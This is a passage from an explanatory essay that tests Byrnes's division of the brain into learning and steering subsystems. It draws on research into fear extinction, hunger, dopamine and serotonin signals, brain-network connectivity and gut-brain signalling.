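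The best evidence for two memories is that the fear can return. It may come back after a delay, after an unexpected shock, or when the animal hears the tone in a different place. *Distinct representational properties of cues and contexts shape fear and reversal learning* explains the effect of place by saying that extinction inhibits the fear mainly where the animal learned that the tone was safe. If D is the strength of the danger memory, S the strength of the safety memory and m how closely the place matches the one where extinction happened, then

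fear = D − m · S

With D = 10 and S = 8, fear is 2 in the original place, where m = 1. In an unfamiliar place where m = 0.25, fear rises to 8, although neither memory has changed. The same problem affects people whose phobias have improved through gradual exposure to what they fear.

In rodents, the safety memory depends on the infralimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. *Backward conditioning reveals flexibility in infralimbic cortex inhibitory memories* cites experiments in which disrupting this area impaired extinction, while stimulating it helped animals recall that the tone was safe. *Pharmacological stimulation of infralimbic cortex after fear conditioning facilitates subsequent fear extinction* (Bayer, Hassell and colleagues, 2024) reports injecting the area with a drug that blocks inhibition. Rats froze less at the tone whether they were injected immediately, one day or 13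 days after learning to fear it.

The prefrontal cortex can therefore hold back fear, but this is a weak objection to Byrnes because the fear of the tone was learned. In extinction, a new learned prediction counteracts the old one, and the innate reaction to the shock remains. The mice that learned to ignore the looming shape are a better test because their fear was innate. Once they had learned to ignore it, they also no longer needed the visual cortex to do so, whereas suppressing the infralimbic cortex makes an extinguished fear harder to hold back.

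### Going without food

Dieters can refuse food, but they can't easily stop being hungry, because eating too little activates AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus. In 2011, Priya Sumithran and colleagues reported that a year after people lost weight on a ten-week diet, they were still hungrier than they had been before the diet. In a wartime experiment at the University of Minnesota, 36 men lived on about half their usual food for nearly six months. They lost about a quarter of their weight, and many became preoccupied with food.

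Fasting differs from placebo relief, in which the unpleasant feeling weakens. Someone who fasts usually still feels hungry but resists eating. Byrnes would say another drive outweighs the hunger, such as a wish for approval or a fear of illness. Most dieters eventually regain much of the weight they lost, as we would expect if hunger persists while the competing motive fades.

Some people have refused food until they died. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners died on hunger strike after 46 to 73 days without food. Nobody can hold their breath until they die, because the brainstem restarts breathing, at the latest when they lose consciousness. This may be because the brainstem can move the diaphragm by itself, while the hypothalamus needs the rest of the brain to get food. The hypothalamus can make food more rewarding and hunger more unpleasant, but it cannot force a person to eat.

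A hunger strike is compatible with Byrnes's view, because innate drives need not always favour survival. Loyalty to comrades or the wish for their respect could outweigh hunger, and both might come from innate social drives. But defenders can find a social motive for almost any sacrifice. To make this explanation testable, they would need to name the motive in advance and predict what would weaken the fast. If the motive were respect, for example, people should be less willing to fast when nobody they admired would ever know. Even this test would not be decisive, because a person can imagine being admired.

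Anorexia nervosa is a harder case. People with this disorder restrict their food until they are dangerously thin, often while their families beg them to eat. Their leptin is low and their ghrelin is usually high, so their bodies are sending the normal signals of starvation. A wish to be thin may explain why they start, but it is less clear why they continue when restricting brings distress and isolation.

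Experiments on rats suggest that beliefs about thinness may not be the whole explanation for anorexia. Rats that can eat for only an hour or so a day usually adapt. If they also have a running wheel, many run more and more, eat too little and would die if the experiment continued. One hypothesis is that hunger triggers an innate tendency to travel in search of food, which interferes with eating. If something similar happens in people, anorexia is partly a conflict between innate drives, and the cortex isn't simply overruling them. Researchers disagree about how closely the rats resemble human patients.

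Another theory is that the restriction began because it was rewarding and continued as a habit after the reward stopped. This would be harder to explain with Byrnes's model, in which the steering subsystem keeps evaluating plans and hunger should count heavily against not eating. He could reply that some reward remains, perhaps relief from anxiety about food. Researchers could test this by measuring whether restriction still reduces anxiety in people who have been ill for years. If it no longer did but they kept restricting, a learned behaviour would be overriding a strong innate drive with no obvious reward to sustain it.

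## Which part do dopamine, serotonin and the other neuromodulators belong to?

In Byrnes's model, the hypothalamus and brainstem reward the cortex for a good plan, so some signal has to carry the reward there. The usual candidate is dopamine, a neuromodulator. Neuromodulators change how whole groups of neurons respond to their other inputs, or how readily their synapses change, and their effects usually last longer than the quick signals that ordinary neurotransmitters pass from one neuron to the next.

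Few cells release these chemicals, but their axons reach much of the brain. Most dopamine cells lie in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes their strong connections to the striatum. Serotonin cells form the raphe nuclei, along the midline of the brainstem. Most of the cortex's noradrenaline comes from the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the pons. These cells belong to the steering subsystem by location.

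Acetylcholine is harder to place. The cortex gets most of its acetylcholine from the basal forebrain, a region near the pallidum that the usual division puts in neither subsystem. But some brainstem cells also release it, including those that help a mouse learn a taste aversion, and so do some cells in the striatum. Acetylcholine as a whole therefore can't belong to one subsystem, though particular groups of cells that release it might. Even for those groups, location is weak evidence of which subsystem they belong to if their signals depend on what the animal has learned.

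### Reward minus expectation

Dopamine's best-known signal is reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In reinforcement learning, the usual formula is

δ = r + V(now) − V(before)

where r is the reward that has just arrived and V is the total future reward that the learner expects. Fuller versions give distant rewards less weight.

Suppose a tone sounds without warning, and a thirsty mouse then has an 80 percent chance of getting a drop of water worth 10. At the tone, the expected reward jumps from 0 to 8, so δ is 8. If the water comes, δ = 10 + 0 − 8 = 2. If it doesn't, δ = 0 + 0 − 8 = −8. Over many trials, the errors after the tone average zero (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8), so the mouse has nothing more to learn about the tone.

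Most midbrain dopamine cells behave much like this. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, they fire faster for one or two tenths of a second when an event is better than predicted, keep firing at the same rate when it is as good as predicted, and fire more slowly when it is worse. But *Fifty years on*, a review of serotonin and depression, says prediction error describes about half of the VTA's dopamine cells well.

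On Byrnes's account, the terms of the formula come from different subsystems. Innate circuits set r by making water rewarding to a thirsty mouse. But no gene specifies what the tone means, so the mouse has to learn V. The dopamine signal therefore differs from the output of the reward function. If the mouse fully expects the water, r is still 10 but δ is 0, and someone who recorded only from dopamine cells might wrongly conclude that the mouse no longer cared about water.

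### Where the subtraction happens

In the simplest circuit, one region would send the dopamine cells a signal for the actual reward, another would send a signal for the expected reward, and the cells would subtract the second from the first. The two subsystems would then meet at a single, easily identified place.

The real inputs are much less orderly. In *Whole-brain mapping of direct inputs to midbrain dopamine neurons*, Watabe-Uchida, Zhu and colleagues (2012) used a rabies virus to trace every region that connects directly to these cells. They found inputs from an unexpectedly wide range of areas, including some that deal with movement, touch and the internal organs. In 2016, Ju Tian and colleagues combined this tracing with recordings from the input cells while mice learned which cues predicted a reward. According to *Minimal Circuit Model of Reward Prediction Error Computations and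 Effects of Nicotinic Modulations*, many of the cells they recorded, across seven areas, responded to both the cue and the reward. The areas included the striatum, the lateral hypothalamus and part of the brainstem, so the two signals were already mixed in both subsystems before they reached the dopamine neurons.

Amo, Uchida and Watabe-Uchida (2023), in *Glutamate inputs send prediction error of reward*, measured the input that dopamine cells receive through glutamate, the brain's main excitatory signal. They gave the dopamine cells of mice a protein that glows when glutamate arrives. The glow was brighter at odours that made a reward more likely, and dimmer at rewards the mouse expected more. When an expected reward did not come, the glow fell below its resting level. The excitatory input alone had nearly every feature of a prediction error.

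The glow adds up the input from many cells, so it could resemble a prediction error even if no single cell carried one. Tian and colleagues did record single cells that carried part of the error. Together, the two studies suggest that the brain does the subtraction in several stages, most of them before the signal reaches the dopamine cells.

The dopamine cells do more than relay this input. Unpleasant events increased the glutamate input but reduced dopamine activity, apparently because inhibitory inputs outweighed the excitation. Opioid painkillers shifted dopamine's response to these events in a positive direction without changing the glutamate input. So how negatively an event is valued in learning depends partly on the balance of inputs to the dopamine cells.

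### Dopamine that strengthens repetition

Some dopamine signals carry no information about reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025, *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*) trained thirsty mice to go to a left or right port for water, depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site and hardly responded to the water.

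The researchers interpret this as an action prediction error:

action error = a − p

Here a is 1 for the action the mouse takes, and p is how strongly the brain predicted that action after that sound. A mouse that goes left half the time has an error of 0.5 whenever it goes left. Once it goes left nine times in ten, the error is 0.1. The dopamine signal did shrink as the mice learned, and changes in how they moved did not explain this. The signal grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, although the mice were making the same movement. Making the reward larger or smaller than usual did not significantly change the signal.

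The signal also reinforces the animal's choices. When the researchers triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as a mouse made its choice, the mouse gradually came to favour that choice. Triggering it when the outcome arrived had no such effect. The mice neither sought nor avoided places where they received the stimulation, so the stimulation strengthened a response without making anything attractive.

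In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, a learner with only the action error kept choosing at random, because repeating past actions doesn't reveal which ones are worth repeating. A learner with only the reward error mastered the task, and one with both errors learned it faster. Results in mice fitted this pattern. Silencing output cells in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but the effect grew steadily once a mouse was choosing correctly more than 65 percent of the time.

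Such habits start with reward but may not need it to continue. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the corresponding region in primates, where learned responses to objects last for more than 100 days without further reward. The habit theory of anorexia requires this kind of mechanism. But the mice in their own experiment earned water throughout, so it does not show that a habit can override a strong drive.

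Dopamine may also respond to surprises that involve neither reward nor movement. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) let rats learn that one neutral cue followed another before either was associated with food. Dopamine release in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues. Byrnes could accommodate this result by treating curiosity as an innate drive, which would make surprise itself slightly rewarding. That reply doesn't work for the action error, because the mice showed no sign of liking the stimulation.

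### Serotonin and the near future

Serotonin has been harder to explain because both rewards and punishments activate the cells that release it. Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2023), in *Serotonin predictively encodes value*, propose that the cells respond to the value of the animal's situation, meaning the reward it can expect from now on:

v = expected (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The subscripts count steps into the future, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Serotonin cells adapt strongly, firing less and less to a steady input, so they respond to change as well as to level. Their output is roughly

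s = v + α · (rate of change of v)

where α sets how much the change matters.

This would explain the response to punishment. Suppose v is −4 during a punishment and climbs steadily to 0 over two seconds as the punishment ends. Halfway through, v is −2 and rising by 2 per second. If α is 2 seconds, s = −2 + 2 × 2 = 2, which is above the resting level of 0 even though the situation is still bad. The theory predicts a burst of activity as a punishment ends, not as it begins.

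In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Harkin and colleagues reanalysed recordings from an earlier experiment. Their formula fitted the activity better than mathematical versions of the older theories did, usually several times better. In Neuroscience News' *Serotonin Helps Your Brain Predict Future Rewards*, Harkin describes the signal as a guess about how good the near future will be, together with how quickly that guess is improving.

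Miyazaki (2024), in *Serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus encode probability rather than value*, argues from recordings in five male mice that these neurons respond to how likely a reward is. A direct test would compare a guaranteed drop of water with a 50% chance of a drop twice as large, which have the same average value but different probabilities. *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value* gives some support to the theory that serotonin signals value, because it reports that serotonin release in part of the striatum depends on the size of the reward and the animal's internal state.

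Either way, a brainstem nucleus is sending out a signal that the animal has learned, though the nucleus probably didn't learn it itself. In Harkin and colleagues' model, the estimate of value comes from elsewhere, and the serotonin cells only emphasise its changes. Harkin and colleagues leave open how the rest of the brain uses the signal. If it directly reinforces recent actions, one possibility they mention, the learner is partly training on its own predictions. Real rewards would then have to keep correcting those predictions, or the signal could go on reinforcing actions that no longer brought rewards.

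### When experience makes dopamine unnecessary

Dopamine's influence can also fade with practice. Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Drives Aggression Learning in Males* summarises a study of male mice by Bing Dai, Dayu Lin and colleagues, published in 2025. When the researchers made the VTA's dopamine cells more active, inexperienced males attacked for twice as long as usual. When they blocked the cells, these males didn't fight at all. Neither treatment changed how long experienced fighters attacked.

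The review *Dopamine modulation of aggression* (Dai and Lin, 2025) adds that male mice whose VTA cells could not make dopamine never became consistent attackers over eight days of encounters. Males whose cells lost this ability after they had become expert fighters remained just as aggressive. Similarly, in an older experiment, haloperidol, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, made novices slower to attack but had no significant effect on mice that had won 20 daily fights.

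The change takes place largely in the lateral septum. In a novice, cells there inhibit one another and block signals from the hippocampus. Dopamine weakens this inhibition, which lets the signals through to regions that promote attack. In an expert the inhibition is already weak, so dopamine has little further effect. This result fits Byrnes's view, because a signal from the brainstem is needed while behaviour is changing, and a learning structure stores the change. But the stored change may be only a general readiness to fight, like the tally of victories in the hypothalamus. Dopamine also seems to open a pathway here, which is a different function from signalling an error.

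In the core of the nucleus accumbens, dopamine looks more like a reward signal. It rises when a mouse attacks and wins, and falls when the mouse loses. Dai and Lin report that stimulating dopamine release there during a defeat made the loser avoid other mice less afterward. So at least some of what a mouse learns from losing seems to depend on the striatum, even if the hypothalamus also stores which rival to avoid.

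The synapses onto dopamine cells can change too. In 2001, Mark Ungless and colleagues found that a single dose of cocaine strengthened the excitatory synapses onto VTA dopamine cells in mice, and the effect was still present five days later. In 2008, Garret Stuber and colleagues reported that these synapses temporarily strengthened while rats learned that a cue predicted sugar. Both teams measured averages, so the change could be a single setting shared by these synapses, as with the synapses onto the hunger cells. If instead only the synapses carrying signals about the cue grew stronger, the midbrain would be storing part of V, and a steering structure would be learning about arbitrary cues.

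Amo and colleagues' results make such storage less necessary, because the glutamate input already reflects how much reward each odour predicts. But they don't rule it out, since an incoming axon that learned to release more glutamate at the dopamine cell would produce the same signal. To test this, researchers could block synaptic change in the VTA while a mouse learned that only one of two odours predicted water, and record the firing of the input cells far from the VTA. If those cells came to distinguish the odours but the dopamine cells didn't, part of the learning would normally take place in the midbrain.

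### Output, interface or third component?

Chen and Macosko call dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline outputs of the steering subsystem. They also place psychiatric illness at the interface between the two subsystems, because the genetic risk for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder is concentrated in cells of the cortex and striatum, while most of the drugs that treat them act on neuromodulators. Neuromodulators could also form a third component, with their own training rules. How they are classified affects Byrnes's claim that the brain has a reward function separate from the learner.

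Treating neuromodulators as output of the steering subsystem fits the location of most of the cells that release them, and it is close to Byrnes's own position. He expects signals from the cortex and striatum to feed into the brainstem's calculation of prediction error, and concedes that it is a little arbitrary which side such a connection belongs to. But the steering subsystem's output then depends on the learning subsystem. If an engineer kept every innate drive but replaced the learning algorithm, the expectations would change, and the dopamine signal would change with them, so the reward function would have to lie somewhere before the dopamine cells.

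The interface view describes the dopamine reward error better. In a reinforcement-learning program, the reward function and the learner are separate pieces of code, and a training step combines their results. The brain's reward function can be separate in the same sense even if no nerve carries reward alone. But the brain's interface has adjustable settings, such as the balance of inputs that opioids alter. Changing those settings could change what an animal learns to pursue without changing its innate drives.

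The case for a third component is strongest for the signals that don't contain reward. The action error in the tail of the striatum is the difference between what the animal did and what it usually does. Acetylcholine from the basal forebrain and noradrenaline may mainly affect attention and how fast synapses change, which would make them settings of the learning algorithm. On this view, the reward function could be entirely separate from the learner and still not determine what the animal does, since some habits would persist through repetition alone. Byrnes's claim about desires could still be true, because a habit is not a desire, but we could predict less of an animal's behaviour from its innate drives.

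All three views leave open whether the brain has a distinct signal for r. Researchers could look for one by varying a mouse's thirst and its expectation of water independently while recording from the cells that respond to water, from the first taste relay in the medulla upwards. A pure reward signal would grow with thirst but would not shrink as the water became predictable. If every signal that grew with thirst also shrank with expectation, the reward function might exist only as a pattern in the wiring, with no group of cells whose activity represents the reward.

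## Are the cortex and the structures below it too interconnected to divide?

The dopamine signal mixes innate and learned information before it leaves the midbrain. Some neuroscientists think most of the brain works this way. In their view, the cortex and the structures below it exchange signals so constantly that a function such as motivation belongs to the whole network. Byrnes needs his two subsystems to do different jobs, but they don't have to be independent, since the steering subsystem couldn't steer anything if the two weren't connected.

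### Loops through the cortex

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa explains in *A Network Model of the Emotional Brain* (2017) that every area of the cortex except the primary visual cortex sends signals to the striatum. The striatum signals to the pallidum, the pallidum to the thalamus, and the thalamus back to one of the areas of cortex that feed this loop.

*Refocusing neuroscience* (Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis, 2022) describes places where such loops meet, although anatomists once thought that many of them ran side by side with little contact. One meeting place is the paraventricular thalamus, which belongs to a similar loop through the central amygdala. Most of its cells send axons to the nucleus accumbens, and most of these cells also branch to other targets, including the central amygdala, so a single cell can influence two loops at once.

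Much of this signalling stays within Byrnes's learning subsystem, which includes the striatum and the central amygdala even though both lie below the cortex. Connections with the hypothalamus and brainstem are a better test of his division. The cingulate cortex sends axons to both, including to the periaqueductal grey (PAG), which also receives the prefrontal signals involved in placebo relief. Electrically stimulating the cingulate cortex affects virtually every automatic function of the body. In the other direction, the hypothalamus and brainstem send many signals to the paraventricular thalamus, which connects with the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the amygdala. Some hypothalamic cells also send axons directly to the cortex.

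Pessoa cites a macaque study that found a core of 17 regions with 92 percent of all possible connections between them, or about 250 out of 272 if each direction counts separately. All 17 regions are in the cortex, so the figure doesn't measure how densely the two subsystems connect. Another analysis found a core that also included the thalamus and other structures below the cortex. Pessoa thinks such studies underestimate the number of connections, because many pathways are still unmapped and most analyses concentrate on the cortex.

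### No region owns emotion

Pessoa also argues that what a region does depends on which other regions it is working with, and that this changes from moment to moment. His team analyzed brain networks in a way that let each region belong to several at once, and found that the regions that belonged to more networks in resting people also took part in a wider variety of tasks. A region's influence can also extend well beyond its own connections. In macaques, for example, temporarily inactivating the amygdala weakened the correlations between other regions, including parts of the prefrontal and temporal cortex.

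According to a review of Pessoa's book for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, he gives each brain region a "functional profile", a record of how much the region takes part in each of many functions, instead of a single function. On this view, the amygdala is not the organ of emotion. In *The Entangled Brain*, Pessoa concludes that the brain cannot be neatly divided into independent parts.

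He finds the usual categories unhelpful for describing behaviour in the wild. A grazing animal that notices a distant predator may keep eating but stay away from it. If it is thirsty enough, it may enter a place where it has met predators before. What it sees, remembers and needs all affect where it goes, and it would be artificial to call some of this emotion and the rest cognition. *Neural architecture of the vertebrate brain* (Pessoa, Medina and colleagues, 2019) argues that combining signals in this way is a basic feature of vertebrate brains rather than one special to the primate prefrontal cortex.

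This is a good argument against putting reason in the cortex and emotion below it, but Byrnes instead divides the brain by how each part gets its contents. In his model, a wish to prove a theorem depends on innate drives as much as hunger does, and getting lunch depends on learned knowledge as much as mathematics does. A region can take part in every kind of behaviour and still use the same learning algorithm throughout, as a computer's memory serves every program without changing how it stores data.

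Brain regions can also be densely connected and still have specialised parts. *Non-human contributions to personality neuroscience* describes the periaqueductal grey (PAG), hypothalamus and amygdala as closely interconnected, yet assigns approach, avoidance and conflict between the two to different parts of the PAG.

### Who regulates the body?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett raises a different objection in *How Emotions Are Made* (2017) and related papers. She argues that the brain's central task is allostasis, anticipating the body's needs and preparing to meet them. On her account the whole brain takes part, but regions of cortex such as the anterior cingulate and anterior insula issue the predictions that adjust the heart, hormones and other organs. Signals from the body then confirm or correct those predictions. She also argues that the brain constructs emotions such as fear using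 learned concepts, rather than producing them with dedicated innate circuits.

Brain imaging gives this view some support. In *Integrating brainstem and cortical functional architectures* (2024), Hansen, Cauzzo and colleagues recorded activity in 400 regions of cortex and 58 brainstem nuclei while 20 healthy adults rested with their eyes closed. On average, activity in a brainstem nucleus correlated more closely with activity in the cortex than with activity in other brainstem nuclei. The anterior cingulate and anterior insula had some of the strongest correlations with the brainstem. Both regions help sense and control the body's internal state, so Hansen and colleagues speculate that the pattern reflects allostasis.

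They also sorted the nuclei into five groups according to how each correlated with the cortex. The nuclei that sense and control the internal organs were spread across all five. When the team added structures from outside the brainstem, the nucleus accumbens joined the same group as the hypothalamus and the PAG. This group crosses Byrnes's boundary, because he places only the accumbens, of the three, in the learning subsystem.

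But correlations are weak evidence about which region controls which. Suppose a region of cortex and a brainstem nucleus both receive the same arousal signal, with a variance of 3, and each adds independent activity with a variance of 1. Their correlation is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, although neither affects the other. Hansen and colleagues say that their measure implies no direction. It can also miss known connections. The locus coeruleus sends noradrenaline throughout the cortex, but it did not stand out as strongly connected. Pessoa also notes that adults born without the corpus callosum, the main bridge between the two halves of the brain, have correlation patterns similar to other people's.

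The grouping also doesn't show that the accumbens and hypothalamus work in the same way. If someone recorded the activity of every heating system on a street, each thermostat would probably be grouped with its own boiler because the two switch on and off together, even though they are different devices.

Byrnes agrees with Barrett that learned predictions reach the hypothalamus and brainstem and change the body, but they differ over what makes a prediction good. A runner's cortex can learn that a race is about to start and raise the heart rate in advance. To learn this, it needs a signal of how well the body was prepared, which requires a standard for what the body needs. In Byrnes's theory, innate circuits supply that standard. It would count against the theory if the cortex could learn a new standard and the rest of the brain then defended it indefinitely, even when the body was suffering.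 Placebo relief in mice on a hot floor was brief, which suggests that expectations don't usually override the body's needs for long.

### A shallow path beside a deep one

According to the University of Amsterdam's *A new theory sheds light on the shallow structure of the brain* (2023), the "shallow brain hypothesis" proposed that year by Mototaka Suzuki, Cyriel Pennartz and Jaan Aru combines fast, parallel processing with slow processing up the cortical hierarchy. Models of the cortex often include only the hierarchy, in which each area passes its results up to the next. But every cortical area, high or low, also exchanges signals directly with structures such as the thalamus, striatum and brainstem, so even a low area can influence behaviour before the areas above it have finished processing.

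Suzuki and Pennartz later helped to build a computer model of the idea (Lee, Baracco and colleagues, 2026, *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks*). In the model's task, two squares appear and a cue indicates whether to look towards the brighter one or away from it. A short pathway, based on the superior colliculus, compares the squares but can't process the cue. A longer pathway, based on the cortex, does both. When the cue means "look away", the longer pathway suppresses the short one and determines the choice.

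The model took 189 milliseconds on average to look towards the brighter square and 241 to look away. In the experiment that Lee and colleagues used for comparison, the times were 179 and 231, so looking away took 52 milliseconds longer in both. Lee and colleagues say this delay came from the arrangement of the pathways and not from adjusting the model to fit the data. When the task was to look towards the brighter square, the short pathway made most of the easy decisions, and the cortex took over more often as the difference in brightness shrank.

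Here the shallow brain looks much like Byrnes's account of why each subsystem needs its own senses. But Lee and colleagues built the two pathways separately, so the model can't show that real brains keep them separate. It also lacks signals from the short pathway back to the cortex, which are essential to Pessoa's argument. And it leaves open whether the short pathway learns. The researchers trained that pathway by the same method as the cortex in one version and gave it random connections that never changed in another. Both versions were slower to look away, so we can't tell from reaction times alone which is closer to the brain.

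Direct connections from every cortical area also raise the question of where learning happens in Byrnes's division. If a brainstem cell receives signals from thousands of cortical cells, and the genome can't specify in advance what those cells will represent, the brain has to learn how to interpret the signals. The cortex might do this learning by adjusting its signals to suit a brainstem cell whose responses are fixed. The learning could also happen at the synapses onto the brainstem cell, in which case open-ended learning would occur at the boundary between the subsystems.

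### Rooms, thermostats and boilers

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of how parts can interact and still be worth studying separately. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside them. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on the overall behavior of the other parts, not on the details inside them.

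His example is a well-insulated building. The walls between rooms let through little heat, but the partitions between cubicles in each room let through a lot. If two spaces exchange heat at rate r, the difference in their temperatures after time t is

D(t) = D(0) · e^(−2rt)

If heat passes between two cubicles at a rate of 1 per hour and between two rooms at 0.01 per hour (both rates are invented), then after three hours 0.25 percent of the temperature difference between the cubicles remains, compared with 94 percent of the difference between the rooms. From then on, one thermometer per room would be enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

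Simon pointed out that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong interactions over long distances, so the parts of a brain need not be made up of neighbouring regions. If the correlations that Hansen and colleagues measured reflect the strength of interaction, the brainstem isn't a single part in Simon's sense, because its nuclei interact more with the cortex than with one another. *Simon on complexity* (2013) also identifies non-linearity as a problem for Simon's approach, and in a non-linear system even a weak interaction can have a large effect. For example, a faint signal from another part of the brain might be enough to make a frightened mouse run instead of freeze.

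Parts can be distinct without passing Simon's test, however. Suppose that a boiler heats a house at rate h(S − T), where S is the thermostat setting and T the indoor temperature, and that the house loses heat at rate c(T − O), where O is the temperature outside. The house settles at

T = (hS + cO) / (h + c)

With S = 20, O = 0, h = 9 and c = 1, the house stays at 18 degrees. It makes no sense to ask how many of those degrees come from the thermostat and how many from the boiler, because each depends on the other. But raising the setting to 22 warms the house to 19.8 degrees, while doubling the boiler's power with the setting still at 20 warms it to about 18.9. The setting determines the target temperature, and the boiler's power determines how close the house gets to it. Disconnecting the thermostat would change the correlation between the boiler's output and the weather, much as inactivating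 the amygdala changed the correlations between other brain regions.

Philosophers have made similar replies to Pessoa. *Not Every Thing Must Go* accepts that cognitive neuroscience needs substantial revision but warns that Pessoa's more radical proposals may be counterproductive. *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* questions whether we have to stop dividing the brain into parts just because each part's function depends on context.

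Bechtel (2023), in *Rethinking cognitive architecture*, takes a middle position. He describes the brain as a network of different kinds of information processor, including the hypothalamus, the basal ganglia and the brainstem circuits that generate rhythmic movements. The network is "heterarchical", meaning that no part controls all the others. If Bechtel is right, the brain has distinct parts, but possibly of more than two kinds. Byrnes can accept many kinds of processor within each subsystem, as long as the difference between learned and innate contents is still the best guide to where goals come from.

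### What would show that the functions can't be separated?

Byrnes concedes that a connection between the subsystems could belong to either. This does little harm to the division if the connection only carries a signal, just as we can tell a thermostat from a boiler without deciding which one the wire between them belongs to. The concession would matter much more if the connection stored a lot of learned information and also determined what the animal found rewarding.

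Byrnes's theory needs a reward rule that stays much the same while the animal learns. If b is the state of the body and x the signals from the learning subsystem, the reward is

r = R(b, x)

Learning can change x, and therefore the reward, to any extent. The functions would be inseparable only if learning also rewrote the rule R in an open-ended way.

Experimenters could look for this by recording the cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem that receive the signals, before and after a mouse learned something. Each time, they would use light to activate the same incoming fibres in the same patterns, with the mouse's body in the same state. If the cells' responses stayed the same, the learning would have taken place earlier in the pathway. If the responses grew stronger or weaker by the same proportion for every pattern, the cells would have changed a single setting. But if the response to each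 of many arbitrary patterns changed separately, in ways that reflected what that particular mouse had been through, R itself would contain learned content. The cells that make a defeated mouse avoid one rival may change in this way. One such group would be an exception, but the division would fail if most of the cells that assign reward did the same.

Experiments that disconnect or switch on parts of the brain, like those on taste aversion and hunger, already separate some of the functions. Pessoa could reply that a part may behave differently once it is cut off from the rest, or when a laser drives it harder than its natural inputs would. A better experiment would make small changes in an intact animal and measure both what the animal works for and how skillfully it gets it. If changing a drive mostly altered what the animal worked for, and changing its cortex mostly altered its skill, the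 two functions would be separable despite the connections between them. If either change affected both about equally, whichever drive and area of cortex the experimenters chose, knowing which subsystem a structure belonged to would not help predict what it did.

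## How much of motivation comes from outside the brain?

Critics could say that the reward rule r = R(b, x) gives the body too small a role, because the state of the body, b, is only an input. An infection can make a starving mouse refuse food, and pregnancy hormones can make a rat attracted to pups it used to avoid. If the gut, fat, gonads and immune system determine what an animal wants, its goals don't come from the hypothalamus and brainstem alone.

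How much this matters for Byrnes's division depends on what the body contributes. The body may only supply information, as a thermometer gives a thermostat a reading without affecting the target temperature, or it may help determine what counts as good and how much it counts. Its signals could also act directly on the cortex or striatum, changing what the animal wants without involving the steering subsystem.

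### How the body's signals reach the brain

The blood carries hormones and immune molecules, but the tightly sealed walls of the brain's blood vessels, known as the blood–brain barrier, keep most of the larger ones out. A few small regions have leaky vessels. One is the area postrema in the brainstem, which can trigger vomiting when it detects a poison. Another is in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus. A third lies next to the arcuate nucleus, which contains the AgRP hunger cells.

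Signals also travel along the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut, heart and other organs to the nucleus of the solitary tract (NTS) in the medulla. *Neural representation of cytokines by vagal sensory neurons* reports that some vagal cells respond to only one cytokine, a type of immune messenger, while others respond to several with different patterns of activity.

The leaky regions of the blood-brain barrier and the nucleus of the solitary tract (NTS) are in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so most signals from the body reach the steering subsystem first. Sex hormones are an exception, because they dissolve in fat and can cross the barrier anywhere. In 1990, Catherine Woolley and colleagues found that certain cells in the rat hippocampus lose about 30 percent of their dendritic spines within a day at one stage of the ovarian cycle. Ovarian hormones can therefore alter part of the learning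 subsystem, but this probably affects how well the rat learns more than what it wants.

### Why mice come to prefer sugar to sweetener

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, offered mice a glucose solution and an artificial sweetener at concentrations they liked about equally at first. Within 48 hours, the mice drank almost nothing but the glucose. Mice without working sweet receptors made the same switch, so taste can't explain it. Calories can't explain it either, because mice developed the same preference for a form of glucose that the body cannot use for energy.

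The signal starts in the wall of the intestine, where a protein called SGLT1 carries glucose into the cells. About 4 percent of the vagal neurons imaged (205 of 4,803) responded to a ten-second pulse of glucose in the gut, and the signal went on to the NTS. When the researchers silenced the sugar-responsive cells there, mice still preferred both glucose and sweetener to water, but they never came to prefer glucose to sweetener. The researchers then took whichever flavour the mice liked less, cherry or grape, and added a drug that switched on these NTS cells. The mice's preference for that flavour rose from 18 to 61 percent.

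The gut does help define what counts as sugar. Fructose also contains calories, but SGLT1 doesn't carry it, and it doesn't create the preference. Any sense organ plays a similar role. The pigments in the eye determine which light an animal can respond to, but we wouldn't say the eye sets the animal's goals. The value of glucose seems to come from the brain, since switching on the NTS cells created a preference even with no sugar in the drink. The mouse learns which flavour goes with the signal, as Byrnes's model would predict.

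The vagus may not be the only route. According to *Learning of food preferences*, several studies found that animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons cut the vagus below the diaphragm. But in Tan and colleagues' experiment, silencing the vagal sensory neurons prevented the preference for sugar over sweetener. The two kinds of learning may depend on different signals.

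Glucose in the gut also quickly activates the frontal cortex. *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication* (Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues, 2025) reports that this activation depends on the vagus and on dopamine, so the signal seems to reach the cortex through the brainstem rather than bypassing it. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar circuit for fat.

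### A gut hormone that the brain makes for itself

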